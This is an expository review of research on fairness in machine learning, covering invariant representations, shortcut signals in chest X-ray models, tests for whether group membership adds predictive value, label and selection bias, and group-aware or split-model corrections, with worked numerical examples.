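A neural network first turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then makes its prediction from that list. A developer who cannot hide the group in the input can try to remove it from the representation instead. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that this can create new bias. They distinguish two goals:

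- **Marginal invariance** means that the representation has the same distribution in every group, so nobody could use it to guess a person's group. The model then has to flag the same share of each group.
- **Class-conditional invariance** means that the distributions match among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. The model then finds the same share of true cases in each group and wrongly flags the same share of everyone else. This is the fairness criterion known as equalized odds.

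Marginal invariance conflicts with accuracy when the outcome is more common in one group. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of the two groups that have the outcome, and e₀ and e₁ the shares that the model classifies wrongly. If the model flags a share q of a group, at least |q − πₐ| of that group's classifications must be wrong, since only errors can make the two shares differ. With the same q for both groups, adding the errors together gives

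**e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|**

In one version of the Adult income dataset, 6% of women and 31% of men earn more than $50,000. If a model flags the same share of women and men as high earners, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 25 percentage points. For example, a model that flags 31% of each group could be right about every man but must be wrong about at least a quarter of the women. Requiring class-conditional invariance imposes no such minimum, because a perfect classifier would satisfy it.

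Imperfect models often make more errors than this minimum anyway, so the bound alone does not show how much marginal invariance adds to errors in practice. Parikh and colleagues measured this effect on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, detecting fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). They varied the gap in prevalence, for example by deleting half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer, or from women in the X-ray data. They then reshaped the representation until the groups' distributions nearly matched, and trained separate models, called probes, to check whether the group could still be recovered from it.

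The table shows the results with half of the positives deleted. The gap is the difference between the groups' error rates under equalized odds, so lower is better.

| Data and groups | AUC: ordinary | Marginal | Class-conditional | Gap: ordinary | Marginal | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), sex | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Occupation (Dutch census), sex | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
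| Violent crime, racial make-up of area | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Credit default, sex | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Edema, sex | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly, sex | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Marginal invariance lowered the AUC on every tabular dataset and widened the gap on four of the five. The X-ray results look much better, with a loss of only 0.01 in AUC and a smaller gap. But the method did not fully remove information about sex from the X-ray representations, since probes could still recover it with an AUC of about 0.63.

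The Adult result also depends on the cut-off. The table uses a cut-off chosen to balance the two kinds of error. With a cut-off of 50%, marginal invariance shrinks the gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model then flags very few people in either group.

Narrowing the gaps between groups made the X-ray models less well calibrated. The ordinary edema model's risk predictions were correct on average for women and about 1 point too low for men. With marginal invariance, the predictions were 7 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men, the usual result when a model cannot tell the groups apart and averages across them. Class-conditional invariance reduced these errors only to 5 points for women and 2 points for men.

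Class-conditional invariance can also hide differences among people who have the same disease. If men with the disease tend to have severe cases and women tend to have mild ones, matching the distributions gives a severely ill man and a mildly ill woman the same representation.

The researchers deleted cases from the test data too, so these comparisons treat the deleted cases as if they had never existed. In the edema test, 20.5% of the women's remaining images were positive, against 30.9% of the men's. Restoring the deleted images would raise the women's figure to about 34%. If the deletions represent ill women who never entered the data, the ordinary model would underestimate women's risk, and the invariant model's higher predictions would probably be closer to the truth. As with adding the group to a model, whether the invariant model is better depends on how the recorded gap compares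 with the true one.

### Shortcut or real signal

The case for removing group information is that a model may use it as a shortcut, a pattern that holds in the training data but has no clinical basis. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in models for chest X-rays, skin images and eye images. Their chest X-ray models tended to have larger gaps between groups in the share of ill patients missed when the models' representations revealed more about the group. The correlation was 0.82 for models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, with groups defined by age.

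Yang and colleagues also tested the models at hospitals that had supplied no training data, in 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that revealed least about the group led to smaller gaps at these hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This is the best evidence for the shortcut theory, because a pattern specific to one hospital should fail at another.

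The correlation at the original hospital is less convincing. Even the best possible model usually misses different shares of cases in groups with different risks, so a model that captures a real difference may also show a larger gap in missed cases. For the task of spotting normal X-rays, the models with smaller gaps in missed cases had larger gaps in calibration, as we would expect if some of the group information was a real signal. Yang and colleagues note that a model that encodes a group does not necessarily use that information, and that sex can be a cause of disease.

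The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because removing excess group information may help even where removing all of it does harm. One of the most successful methods in Yang and colleagues' tests trains a network so that a second network cannot predict the group. When Parikh and colleagues tried this method on the edema task, probes could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.95, yet the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They suggest that earlier studies saw benefits because the methods had removed only part of the group information.

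An AUC of 0.5 is too low a benchmark for judging whether a model reveals excess information about the group. If 6% of women and 31% of men have the outcome, then the outcome alone predicts sex with an AUC of 0.625, so even a perfect model would reveal that much. Probes recovered sex from the ordinary Adult model with an AUC of 0.93, and from the class-conditional one with an AUC of 0.62.

A sharper test is to look for group information in both the representation and the predictions, among people with the same outcome. Among patients with the same edema label, probes recovered sex with an AUC of 0.98 from the ordinary model's representation but only 0.61 from its final prediction. Most of what the network encoded about sex therefore had little effect on its prediction. The sex information left in the prediction could reflect a shortcut or the severity of the edema.

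Another approach is to remove a suspected cue from the images and check whether diagnosis gets worse. Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to a box around the lungs and tested the models at a second hospital. The AUC for recovering race from the disease model fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while diagnostic AUC barely changed (0.742 to 0.738), so diagnosis barely depended on the racial information that cropping removed. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at the second hospital but rose slightly at the original one. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them hid race better but cut diagnostic AUC to 0.696.

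A model can fail at a new hospital without having used a shortcut, because the disease may be more or less common in one group there. Comparing patients who are alike in other respects helps distinguish these explanations. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases mostly removed the tendency to miss disease in Black patients. The disease models in that work encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that they had learned little or no racial shortcut from the diagnoses.

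All these tests rely on recorded diagnoses, so if the records miss more disease in one group, a shortcut can be mistaken for a real signal. A more reliable check would compare the predictions with diagnoses made another way, such as by giving a CT scan to every patient in a small sample.

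## How to tell which difference is present

Developers usually check whether a model is fair by comparing its accuracy across groups, which is called disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Krones and colleagues argued in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) that choices in the design of these evaluations influence their conclusions. Pfohl and colleagues show that even a careful comparison can mislead, because accuracy can differ between groups when the model has no fault and be the same when it has one.

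### Why comparing accuracy is not enough

Suppose four-fifths of group 1 is young and four-fifths of group 2 is old. In both groups, the young have a 10% risk of illness and the old have a 30% risk, and a model predicts exactly these risks. Its average squared error is 0.09 for the young and 0.21 for the old, because outcomes are harder to predict when the risk is closer to 50%. Its average error is therefore 0.114 for group 1 and 0.186 for group 2. The model looks much worse for group 2, but no model using only age and group could do better.

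Suppose two groups of equal size have identical features but risks of 40% and 60%. The best group-blind prediction is 50% for everyone, and the squared error is 0.25 in both groups. The groups therefore show no gap in accuracy, although every prediction is 10 points away from the group's true risk. A group-aware model would cut the error to 0.24 in both groups.

### Testing whether group still matters

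A more useful question is whether knowing the group helps predict the outcome among people with the same features. If it does not, the outcome Y is independent of the group A given the features X, meaning the groups have the same conditional risk. Of the four simple shifts, only covariate shift has this property.

One test is to train a group-blind model and a group-aware model on the same data and compare them on held-out records. If the group-aware model predicts better, group membership carries information that the features lack.

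The other way needs only the blind model. Pfohl and colleagues compare its performance on a group with its performance on the whole population, after reweighting the population to have that group's features:

**Tₐ = performance on group a − performance on the reweighted population**

In the example with young and old people, the calculation for group 2 goes as follows:

1. Estimate the chance that a person of each age belongs to group 2. It is 20% for the young and 80% for the old.
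2. Use that chance as a weight for everyone of that age, in both groups. The 1,000 young people now count as 200 and the 1,000 old people as 800, which is group 2's mix of ages.
3. Calculate the weighted average error: 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.186.
4. Subtract this from group 2's own error, which is also 0.186. T is zero, so the difference in age explains the whole gap.

The next table adds a case in which group 2's risk is 10 points higher at each age.

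| | Same risks in both groups | Group 2's risks 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Blind prediction for the young | 10% | 12% |
| Blind prediction for the old | 30% | 38% |
| Error in group 2 | 0.186 | 0.2256 |
| Error in the reweighted population | 0.186 | 0.2096 |
| T for group 2 | 0 | 0.016 |
| T for group 1 | 0 | −0.016 |

A T of 0.016 shows that the conditional risks differ, but it does not measure the harm from blindness. A group-aware model would lower group 2's error by only 0.0016, to 0.224. The rest of T arises because group 2's risks are closer to 50% and therefore harder to predict. To measure the harm, developers have to compare the group-blind model with the group-aware one.

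T can also be zero when the risks differ. In the example with risks of 40% and 60%, the squared error is 0.25 for both groups and for the population, so T is zero. But if the model flags everyone, its precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is 40% in one group and 60% in the other. T is therefore worth calculating for several measures of performance.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for dividing a gap in performance into parts, which Pfohl and colleagues built on. The method compares two populations mainly on the kinds of people common in both, since nobody can compare risks at feature values that only one population has. In the second column of the table, the gap between the groups' errors is 0.11. The method attributes 0.05 of this to different risks at the same age and 0.06 to the difference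 in ages. Pfohl and colleagues also applied the method to their own data, with largely similar results.

### What explains a gap under each type of shift

Developers can also match the groups on the outcome or the model's predicted risk instead of the features. Pfohl and colleagues worked out which of these matches removes the performance gap, assuming the best possible model and no selection bias.

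| Type of shift | Is the best blind model calibrated for each group? | What explains its performance gap? | What explains the best group-aware model's gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Features, or predicted risk | Features, or predicted risk |
| Label shift | No | Outcome | Predicted risk |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | No | None of the three alone | Predicted risk |

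Matching on predicted risk amounts to checking whether people with the same prediction have the same actual risk in every group. The best group-aware model always passes this check.

An audit that checks only a model's sensitivity and specificity can miss the problem in the label shift row. In the earlier flu example, a feverish child has flu with probability 47% in one school and 7% in the other. If the schools are the same size, the best blind prediction for a feverish child is about 32%, which is much too low for one school and much too high for the other. Yet a rule that flags every feverish child catches 80% of flu cases in each school and wrongly flags 10% of the other children, so it looks fair on both measures.

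Suppose the model is then given each child's school, and staff test every child with a predicted risk above 20%. They will test feverish children only in the first school. Sensitivity is then 80% in the first school and zero in the other, even though the predictions are now correct.

### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on artificial data with one numeric feature and two groups. For each type of shift, they generated 50,000 records for training and 20,000 for testing, and fitted blind, group-aware and split models based on decision trees.

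The results generally matched the theory. Adding the group improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the feature already almost identified the group. Matching on the feature explained the performance gap only in those two cases. A T of zero can therefore indicate either covariate shift or groups that hardly overlap.

When the models were given group membership, sensitivity and specificity did not both improve. Often one rose while the other fell, as in the hospital admissions study by Licoppe and colleagues. Net benefit, which combines both kinds of error, improved. However, the simulated differences between groups were large. Under outcome shift, for example, the feature raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other.

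The researchers then used US census survey records from California to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 (950,197 records) and, separately, whether someone on a low income had public health insurance (729,432 records). They divided people into six racial and ethnic groups.

Adding race improved predictions of insurance for nearly every group, and matching on the features generally failed to explain the gaps in performance. The improvements were smaller for income, and the features explained more of the gaps.

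The groups' overall rates did not show this. The share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20.0% of Hispanic people to 50.4% of White people, a gap of 30 points. The share with public insurance ranged from 28.6% of Asian people to 50.7% of Black people, a gap of 22 points. Education, occupation, working hours and the other features mostly accounted for the larger gap but not the smaller one.

The blind models' calibration errors were small in both tasks. For income, the error mainly affected the group labelled "Other", which combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Giving the model race as an input did not fix the error, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's size may be responsible, since it had only 8,910 records, less than 1% of the total. A tree can in principle separate such a small group,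 but doing so barely lowers the average loss. A developer who compared the blind model only with the one given race might therefore have concluded that race did not matter for this group.

### When a poor model gives the wrong answer

The theory describes the best possible models, and a poor model can make the test misleading in either direction.

T can be zero even when the model fits badly. Suppose the young have a 10% risk and the old a 30% risk in both groups, but the model predicts 10% for everyone. It underestimates the risk of every old person by 20 points, and most of group 2 is old. T is still zero, because the model makes the same errors for people of the same age in either group. This result correctly indicates that the groups have the same conditional risk, but it doesn't reveal the underestimate.

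A poor model can also suggest a difference that does not exist. A model that uses group but ignores age will predict each group's average risk, 14% for group 1 and 26% for group 2. It will beat a blind model that also ignores age, even though group adds nothing once age is taken into account. A model that is too simple to use a feature properly can cause the same error on a smaller scale. A poor estimate of who belongs to which group can also create a false difference, because the reweighted population will not match the group's features.

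T is an average, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a later method that first checks whether covariate or outcome shift greatly reduces performance in any subgroup. If so, it searches for the variables whose shifts explain the fall. The user must choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest change worth finding.

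A small group may have too few cases. If 2% of a group of 1,000 have a disease, sensitivity depends on 20 people, and an estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, warn that when an audit finds no disparity, it can mean that none exists, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small. In their tests on synthetic data, a diagnostic for the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong features, it missed all 48 problems they had built into the model and produced no warning.

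Records of race can also be wrong. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared children's medical records with what their parents reported. The recorded race matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. Such errors can make real differences between groups look smaller. If two groups have risks of 10% and 20%, but a quarter of the people recorded in each group belong to the other, the recorded risks will be 12.5% and 17.5%.

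### Biased records

The test uses recorded outcomes, so biased labels can make its result wrong even with a perfect model and unlimited data. In the earlier example, where doctors miss 40% of group B's cases, a true risk of 20% in both groups is recorded as 20% in group A and 12% in group B, and the test finds a difference that is not real. If the true risks are 12% in group A and 20% in group B, the same errors make both recorded risks 12%, and the test misses the real difference. Selection that depends on the outcome can create or hide a difference in the same way.

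A model already in use can also distort the outcomes. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains that when a high score leads to treatment, a calibrated model may appear to overestimate risk. If patients with a predicted risk of 30% get a drug that halves it, only 15% will fall ill. If only one group can get the drug, the model will seem wrong for that group alone.

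Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, show that testing on biased data can also mislead developers about whether a remedy works. They deleted some of one group's records and applied a method that removes correlations with group membership. The method seemed to help more as the bias grew when they tested it on the biased data, but it brought no significant improvement on the original data.

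Some methods look for signs of label bias within the dataset. Ceccon and colleagues measure whether a model separates positives from negatives less well in the disadvantaged group, which could happen if many of that group's labels were wrong. In nearly all of their datasets, the measure rose when they flipped labels, though it barely changed in the reoffending data. But a model can also separate positives from negatives less well in one group for other reasons, such as limited credit histories, and they accept that it may be impossible to tell bias from a natural difference.

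*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) takes a similar approach to images where people have outlined parts of a face. When the researchers shrank one group's outlines by 25% and then 50%, the estimated error rate for that group rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and then 15.0%, while the other group's stayed near 3%. The paper treats such figures only as signs of possible bias and uses a small set of correct labels to confirm them.

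### Checking the labels

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers often acknowledge label bias but rarely measure it. Measuring it requires information from outside the process that produced the labels.

The most direct evidence is a second, better measurement of the outcome, as when Obermeyer and colleagues compared medical costs with health. Another example, cited by Roy and colleagues, is a 2020 study of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood. Readings of at least 92% when the true level was below 88% were three times as frequent in Black patients as in White patients. A model trained to predict oximeter readings would reproduce that error.

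If a second measurement is too expensive to collect for everyone, researchers can collect it for a sample. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* compares diagnosis codes for hepatitis C with true infection status in 418 patients. It then simulates a range of plausible error rates to estimate how common the infection is.

To detect missed cases, the sample has to include people recorded as healthy. In the same example, with 1,000 people in each group, doctors record all 200 cases in group A but only 120 of the 200 in group B. The 880 people in group B with no diagnosis include 80 who are ill. Checking 100 of them at random would find about nine missed cases, while the same check in group A would find none. Reviewing only the patients with a diagnosis would find no errors in either group.

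Reading patients' charts may not be enough, since someone who never saw a doctor has nothing useful in their chart. Linking several data sources can fill some of the gaps. For example, *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* compares health records in Florida with insurance claims to measure the errors caused by incomplete patient records.

The timing of diagnoses is indirect evidence of underdiagnosis. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, note that features and outcomes alone cannot reveal unequal underdiagnosis, but that records of tests and the stage of disease at diagnosis can help. If doctors tend to diagnose one group later, they have probably missed more of its early cases. But late diagnosis is not proof, because the disease might instead progress faster in that group.

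Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied this reasoning to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people in the UK. Among people with no disease or early disease, the odds of having a urine test were 0.69 times as high for women as for men, after adjusting for other characteristics. The odds were 1.49 times as high for people who were not White as for White people. The researchers suspect that other illnesses, which they did not account for, may explain this difference between ethnic groups.

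### Using known rates of underreporting

Earlier research sometimes estimates how many cases the records miss. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) cites an estimate that doctors diagnose about 25% of cases of intimate partner violence, and that this share varies by race. Suppose the recorded risk is 1% in two groups, but doctors record 25% of cases in one and 50% in the other. If there are no false positives, the true risks are 4% and 2%, a difference the central test would not have detected.

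A rare condition and one that doctors rarely record can look the same in the data. Shanmugam and Pierson show that researchers can still estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than another under three assumptions: people with the same symptoms have the same true risk in every group, there are no false positives, and doctors are equally likely to diagnose every case within a group. Under these assumptions, if people with the same symptoms had a recorded risk of 20% in one group and 12% in another, doctors would be diagnosing cases in the second group 60% as often as in the first.

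This assumes that true conditional risks are the same across groups, so it cannot show whether they differ. But as with Favier and colleagues' test, the data can contradict the assumptions. Here, that happens if the ratio between the groups' recorded risks varies with symptoms.

### Checking who entered the data

Comparing a dataset with the population can reveal selection. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) gives the example of UK Biobank, a health study that enrolled more than 500,000 people but only 5.5% of those it invited. Participants were less likely to smoke than the general population and had lower rates of death and cancer. This selection would distort the conditional risk only if ill people were less likely to join than healthy people with the same features, which the comparison doesn't show.

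Following people over time can help when the data lack outcomes for those who weren't tested. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) estimates breast cancer risk for women who were untested when they joined UK Biobank, then checks the estimates against their diagnoses at later visits. Those diagnoses may also be incomplete if some women remain less likely to get tested.

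Random testing avoids this problem because nobody chooses whose outcome becomes known. The US tax authority, the IRS, audits a random sample of returns as well as those it suspects. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) puts the random sample at about 15,000 returns a year. Researchers can use the random audits to estimate how much tax the whole population underreports, which they could not do from targeted audits alone.

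They also helped to explain a racial gap in the IRS's targeted audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not observe race when it selects returns. To check whether the gap reflected a real difference in underreported tax, the researchers used nearly 72,000 randomly audited returns (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*). When they simulated choosing returns by the amount of tax that people had actually underreported, the racial gap reversed (also described in Dallas Post Tribune, *A Stanford collaboration with the Department of the Treasury*). Larger amounts of unpaid tax therefore could not explain the higher audit rate for Black taxpayers.

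A hospital could similarly test a random sample of patients whom doctors would otherwise leave untested, but most of those tests would find nothing. Critics make the same complaint about random tax audits, which burden people who have paid what they owe, and the IRS has been conducting fewer of them.

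## Corrections and the limits on each

Adding group membership as an input to a model helps when the groups' actual risks differ, but it can introduce errors into the predictions when only the records differ. Developers therefore have to choose a correction that fits the cause of the difference. In some fields, the law forbids the correction that would work best.

### Real differences in risk

When the risks really differ, developers can add the group as an input or train split models. With too little data, though, a group can end up worse off than under the blind model. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two conditions that split models should meet:

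- **Rationality:** each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as a blind model trained on everyone.
- **Envy-freeness:** each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model.

If both hold, the members of a group cannot get more accurate predictions on average by hiding their group or lying about it.

On the training data, both conditions hold automatically if developers choose the model with the fewest errors for each group, because the blind model and the other groups' models were among the candidates. They can still fail for new people. Theorem 2 in the paper guarantees them with probability at least 1 − δ if every group has at least this many members:

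**[64 × ln(number of candidate models) + 4 × ln(2 × (number of groups)² / δ)] / gap²**

The gap is the smallest margin by which a group's own model beats the alternatives on the training data. With 1,000 candidate models, four groups, 95% confidence and a gap of 10 percentage points, each group needs about 47,000 people. If the gap is 5 points, each group needs four times as many. These are worst-case figures, but small gains are still hard to guarantee for small groups.

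Ustun and colleagues also built a procedure that decides which groups get their own model. It starts with a blind model and repeatedly splits the data by attributes such as sex or age. It then checks each set of models on held-back records and discards any set in which a group would do significantly better with the blind model or another group's model.

They tested the procedure on five datasets, covering income, sleep apnea, lung cancer and two measures of reoffending. It produced no significant violations of either condition on the test data, whereas training a separate logistic regression for every combination of attributes produced violations on three datasets. In the sleep apnea data, the procedure used only two models and raised one group's accuracy by 30.8 points. Much of the success came from training the models to minimise errors directly, since the same procedure with logistic regression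 produced violations on four datasets.

The check favours splitting, because it keeps a set of models unless there is clear evidence of harm, and small groups rarely provide clear evidence. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers could require evidence of benefit instead. The conditions also apply to groups, not individuals. If a group's own model corrects ten errors and introduces five new ones, it meets the rationality condition, but five people are worse off.

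### Group-aware models that harm a group

Many group-aware models never go through such a check. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show how adding attributes can help overall and still harm one group. Their invented example has 101 people and a linear classifier:

| Group | People | True outcome | Errors, blind model | Errors, group-aware model |
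|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | All negative | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | All positive | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | All positive | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 27 | All negative | 0 | 0 |

The group-aware model halves the number of errors, but it is wrong about every young woman. It adds one amount to the score for being young and another for being female, so it cannot give young women a low score.

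The researchers then trained models on six clinical datasets. Logistic regression with a separate term for each attribute, which they describe as the standard setup, significantly increased the error for at least one group on four of the six. No method of including the attributes avoided harm on every dataset. Split models removed every violation on one dataset, but on another they raised the error by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30.

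They also tested adding race and sex to a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. This lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 points and the rate for White men by 8.1 points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. The test used only a fifth of the patients, so the figures for each group come from few people.

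Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend giving each group whichever model works best for it: the blind model, the group-aware model or its own split model. Black men would get the blind model or their split model, and Black women would get their split model, which made far fewer errors for them. Developers need separate data to confirm the gains, because the best of three models on a small sample may have scored best by chance.

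### Categories that are too broad

A group-aware model still averages over the differences within each group, as the PREVENT results for Asian adults showed. US health records usually put Indian and Chinese patients, for example, in the single category "Asian". Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) examined 418,000 emergency department visits by patients from 26 detailed racial and ethnic groups in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*.

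Across five risk scores, performance often varied more within the broad categories than between them. The detailed groups differed in their outcome rates, their features and how those features related to outcomes.

More detailed categories would reduce the averaging but leave fewer people in each group. Dividing 418,000 visits equally among 26 groups would give about 16,000 visits each, but real groups differ greatly in size. Developers can use data from larger groups to improve estimates for small ones, but that brings back some of the averaging. Even when groups are too small for separate models, detailed categories are useful for checking a model's errors.

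### Using the group only in training

If a model cannot receive the group when it predicts, developers can still use the group during training, for example to make the model select the same share of each group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) object that such a model has to use other features as stand-ins for the group (*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*).

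One study used invented hiring data in which past decisions depended only on experience. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5, and women tended to have longer hair. An ordinary classifier used experience and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. When the researchers trained a group-blind classifier to equalise the hiring rates, it favoured long hair. The rates became almost equal, but accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. The new classifier rejected some women with short hair and more than 12 years of experience, and hired some less experienced men with long hair.

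Theorem 4 in the paper generalises the point. Suppose an employer has decided what share of each group to hire. The most accurate method is to rank people within each group by their probability of success and hire from the top, which sets a separate cut-off for each group. A blind rule that hires the same shares can be as accurate only if it chooses the same people. Otherwise, it passes over someone in favour of a person from the same group who is less likely to succeed.

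The effect was smaller in more realistic data. The researchers took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme and changed 25% of the admitted women's labels to rejections. They trained a blind model to narrow the gap in admission rates. It newly rejected 43 applicants, including five women whose other features resembled those of men. Separate cut-offs achieved the same accuracy with almost the same ratio between women's and men's admission rates (78.3% against 77.6%). Separate cut-offs could also make the rates nearly equal while losing less than one point of accuracy, which the blind method could not do.

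This objection applies to methods that equalise selection rates. Developers can also use group membership in training to reduce the model's loss on the worst-served group, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues did on the 40 datasets. This method aims for accuracy, but the resulting model may still rely on features that reveal group membership.

### The cost of blindness under a fairness constraint

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, study a different requirement called equal opportunity, under which the model should identify the same share of actual positives in each group, within a permitted gap. The best group-aware classifier does this with a separate cut-off for each group. The best blind classifier adjusts the cut-off according to how strongly a person's features suggest one group or the other.

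The blind classifier therefore has to learn how both group membership and the outcome relate to the features. Hou and Zhang prove that having to learn about group membership adds to its error, and that this extra error grows as the constraint has to move the classifier's decisions further. Their lower bound shows that no other method can avoid the extra error in the hardest cases. This error adds to the loss that Lipton and colleagues describe, because Hou and Zhang compare each classifier with the best possible fair classifier of the same kind.

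The extra error can shrink slowly as the data grows. With ten features and modest smoothness assumptions (β = 2 and γ = 0 in the paper's notation), ten times as much data reduces the part of this error due to uncertainty about the group by only about 28%.

The paper also gives a method that keeps the gap within the permitted limit with high probability, whatever the distribution of the data. But the constants in the proof are so large that, for a permitted gap of 10 points and 95% confidence, even the group-aware version needs about 57 million people in each group who have the outcome. The theorem is more useful for comparing blind and group-aware methods than for deciding how much data to collect.

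### When nobody recorded the group

Some developers do not have the sensitive attribute even for training. For this case, the algorithm in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* groups people by their other features. A small neural network assigns each person to a group, while a logistic regression for each group learns to predict the outcome. Training rewards assignments in which each group's model makes fewer errors on that group's members than the other groups' models do. A penalty discourages the network from putting almost everyone in one group, which it otherwise tended to do.

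The table compares the accuracy of two learned groups with that of a single blind logistic regression and of two logistic regressions split by a sensitive attribute.

| Data and attribute | Blind model | Split by the attribute | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Violent reoffending, race | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| Credit risk, sex | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
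| Bank marketing, age | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

On all four datasets, splitting by the attribute did worse than not splitting. The gap was largest on the credit data, which has only 1,000 records, so a shortage of data is a likely cause. The learned groups did best on every dataset, though the paper gives a different figure for them on violent reoffending (83.2%) in another comparison.

The improvement might have little to do with groups. A neural network that chooses between two logistic regressions is more flexible than a single logistic regression, and the comparison does not include an equally flexible group-blind model. Such a model might have done as well, as with the interval rules in the earlier threshold example.

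In data on rearrests, one learned group contained more non-white men under 45 and the other more non-white women aged 25 to 45, but neither matched a demographic group exactly. A model can therefore be better for both learned groups and still be worse for women or for Black defendants. Checking for this requires data on the missing attribute for at least a sample of defendants.

### Biased labels

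The most direct correction for a biased label is to replace it with a better measure, as in the care-management case. Such a measure may be expensive or may not exist.

If developers know the error rates, they can instead correct the recorded risk. Rearranging the flip formula gives

**true risk = (recorded risk − f) / (1 − m − f)**

where m is the missed rate and f the false-positive rate. The correction is only as good as the estimates of these rates, which have to come from outside the recorded data. Developers can also leave out features that help to predict the bias more than the outcome. In the income data, Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels widened the gap between men and women less after they removed the features most closely tied to gender.

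### A fairness constraint as a correction

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that a fairness constraint, which usually lowers accuracy, can improve it when the labels are biased. Suppose an employer has data on 1,500 people in group A and 500 in group B, and half of each group is truly qualified. The best classifier marks half of each group as qualified, and it is correct for 80% of the people it marks as qualified and 80% of the rest. Group A's labels are correct, but half of the qualified people in group B are labelled unqualified.

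| Classifier | Apparent errors in group A | Apparent errors in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best classifier | 300 | 175 | 475 |
| The same for A, but reject all of B | 300 | 125 | 425 |
| Reject everyone | 750 | 125 | 875 |

In the biased records, rejecting everyone in group B looks better than using the best classifier. If the employer requires equal opportunity, however, a classifier must accept the same share of recorded positives in each group. The best classifier accepts 80% in each (600 of 750 in group A and 100 of 125 in group B). A classifier that rejects all of group B must also reject all of group A's recorded positives, which adds hundreds of errors. With this constraint, the best classifier therefore looks best on the biased data too.

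Theorem 4.1 in the paper proves that this works if group A is large enough and outcomes are predictable enough. For example, if group B makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, the result holds however severe the bias is, as long as some positive and some negative records remain. The theorem also covers cases where some members of group B never enter the data, provided that entry depends only on their true outcome.

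The assumptions are strong:

- The best classifier marks the same share of each group as positive and has the same error rate in both. The groups therefore have equal rates of the true outcome.
- Its errors are spread evenly over people with different features.
- The bias affects only group B and does not depend on people's other features.
- Data are unlimited, and the classifier can use the group or infer it.

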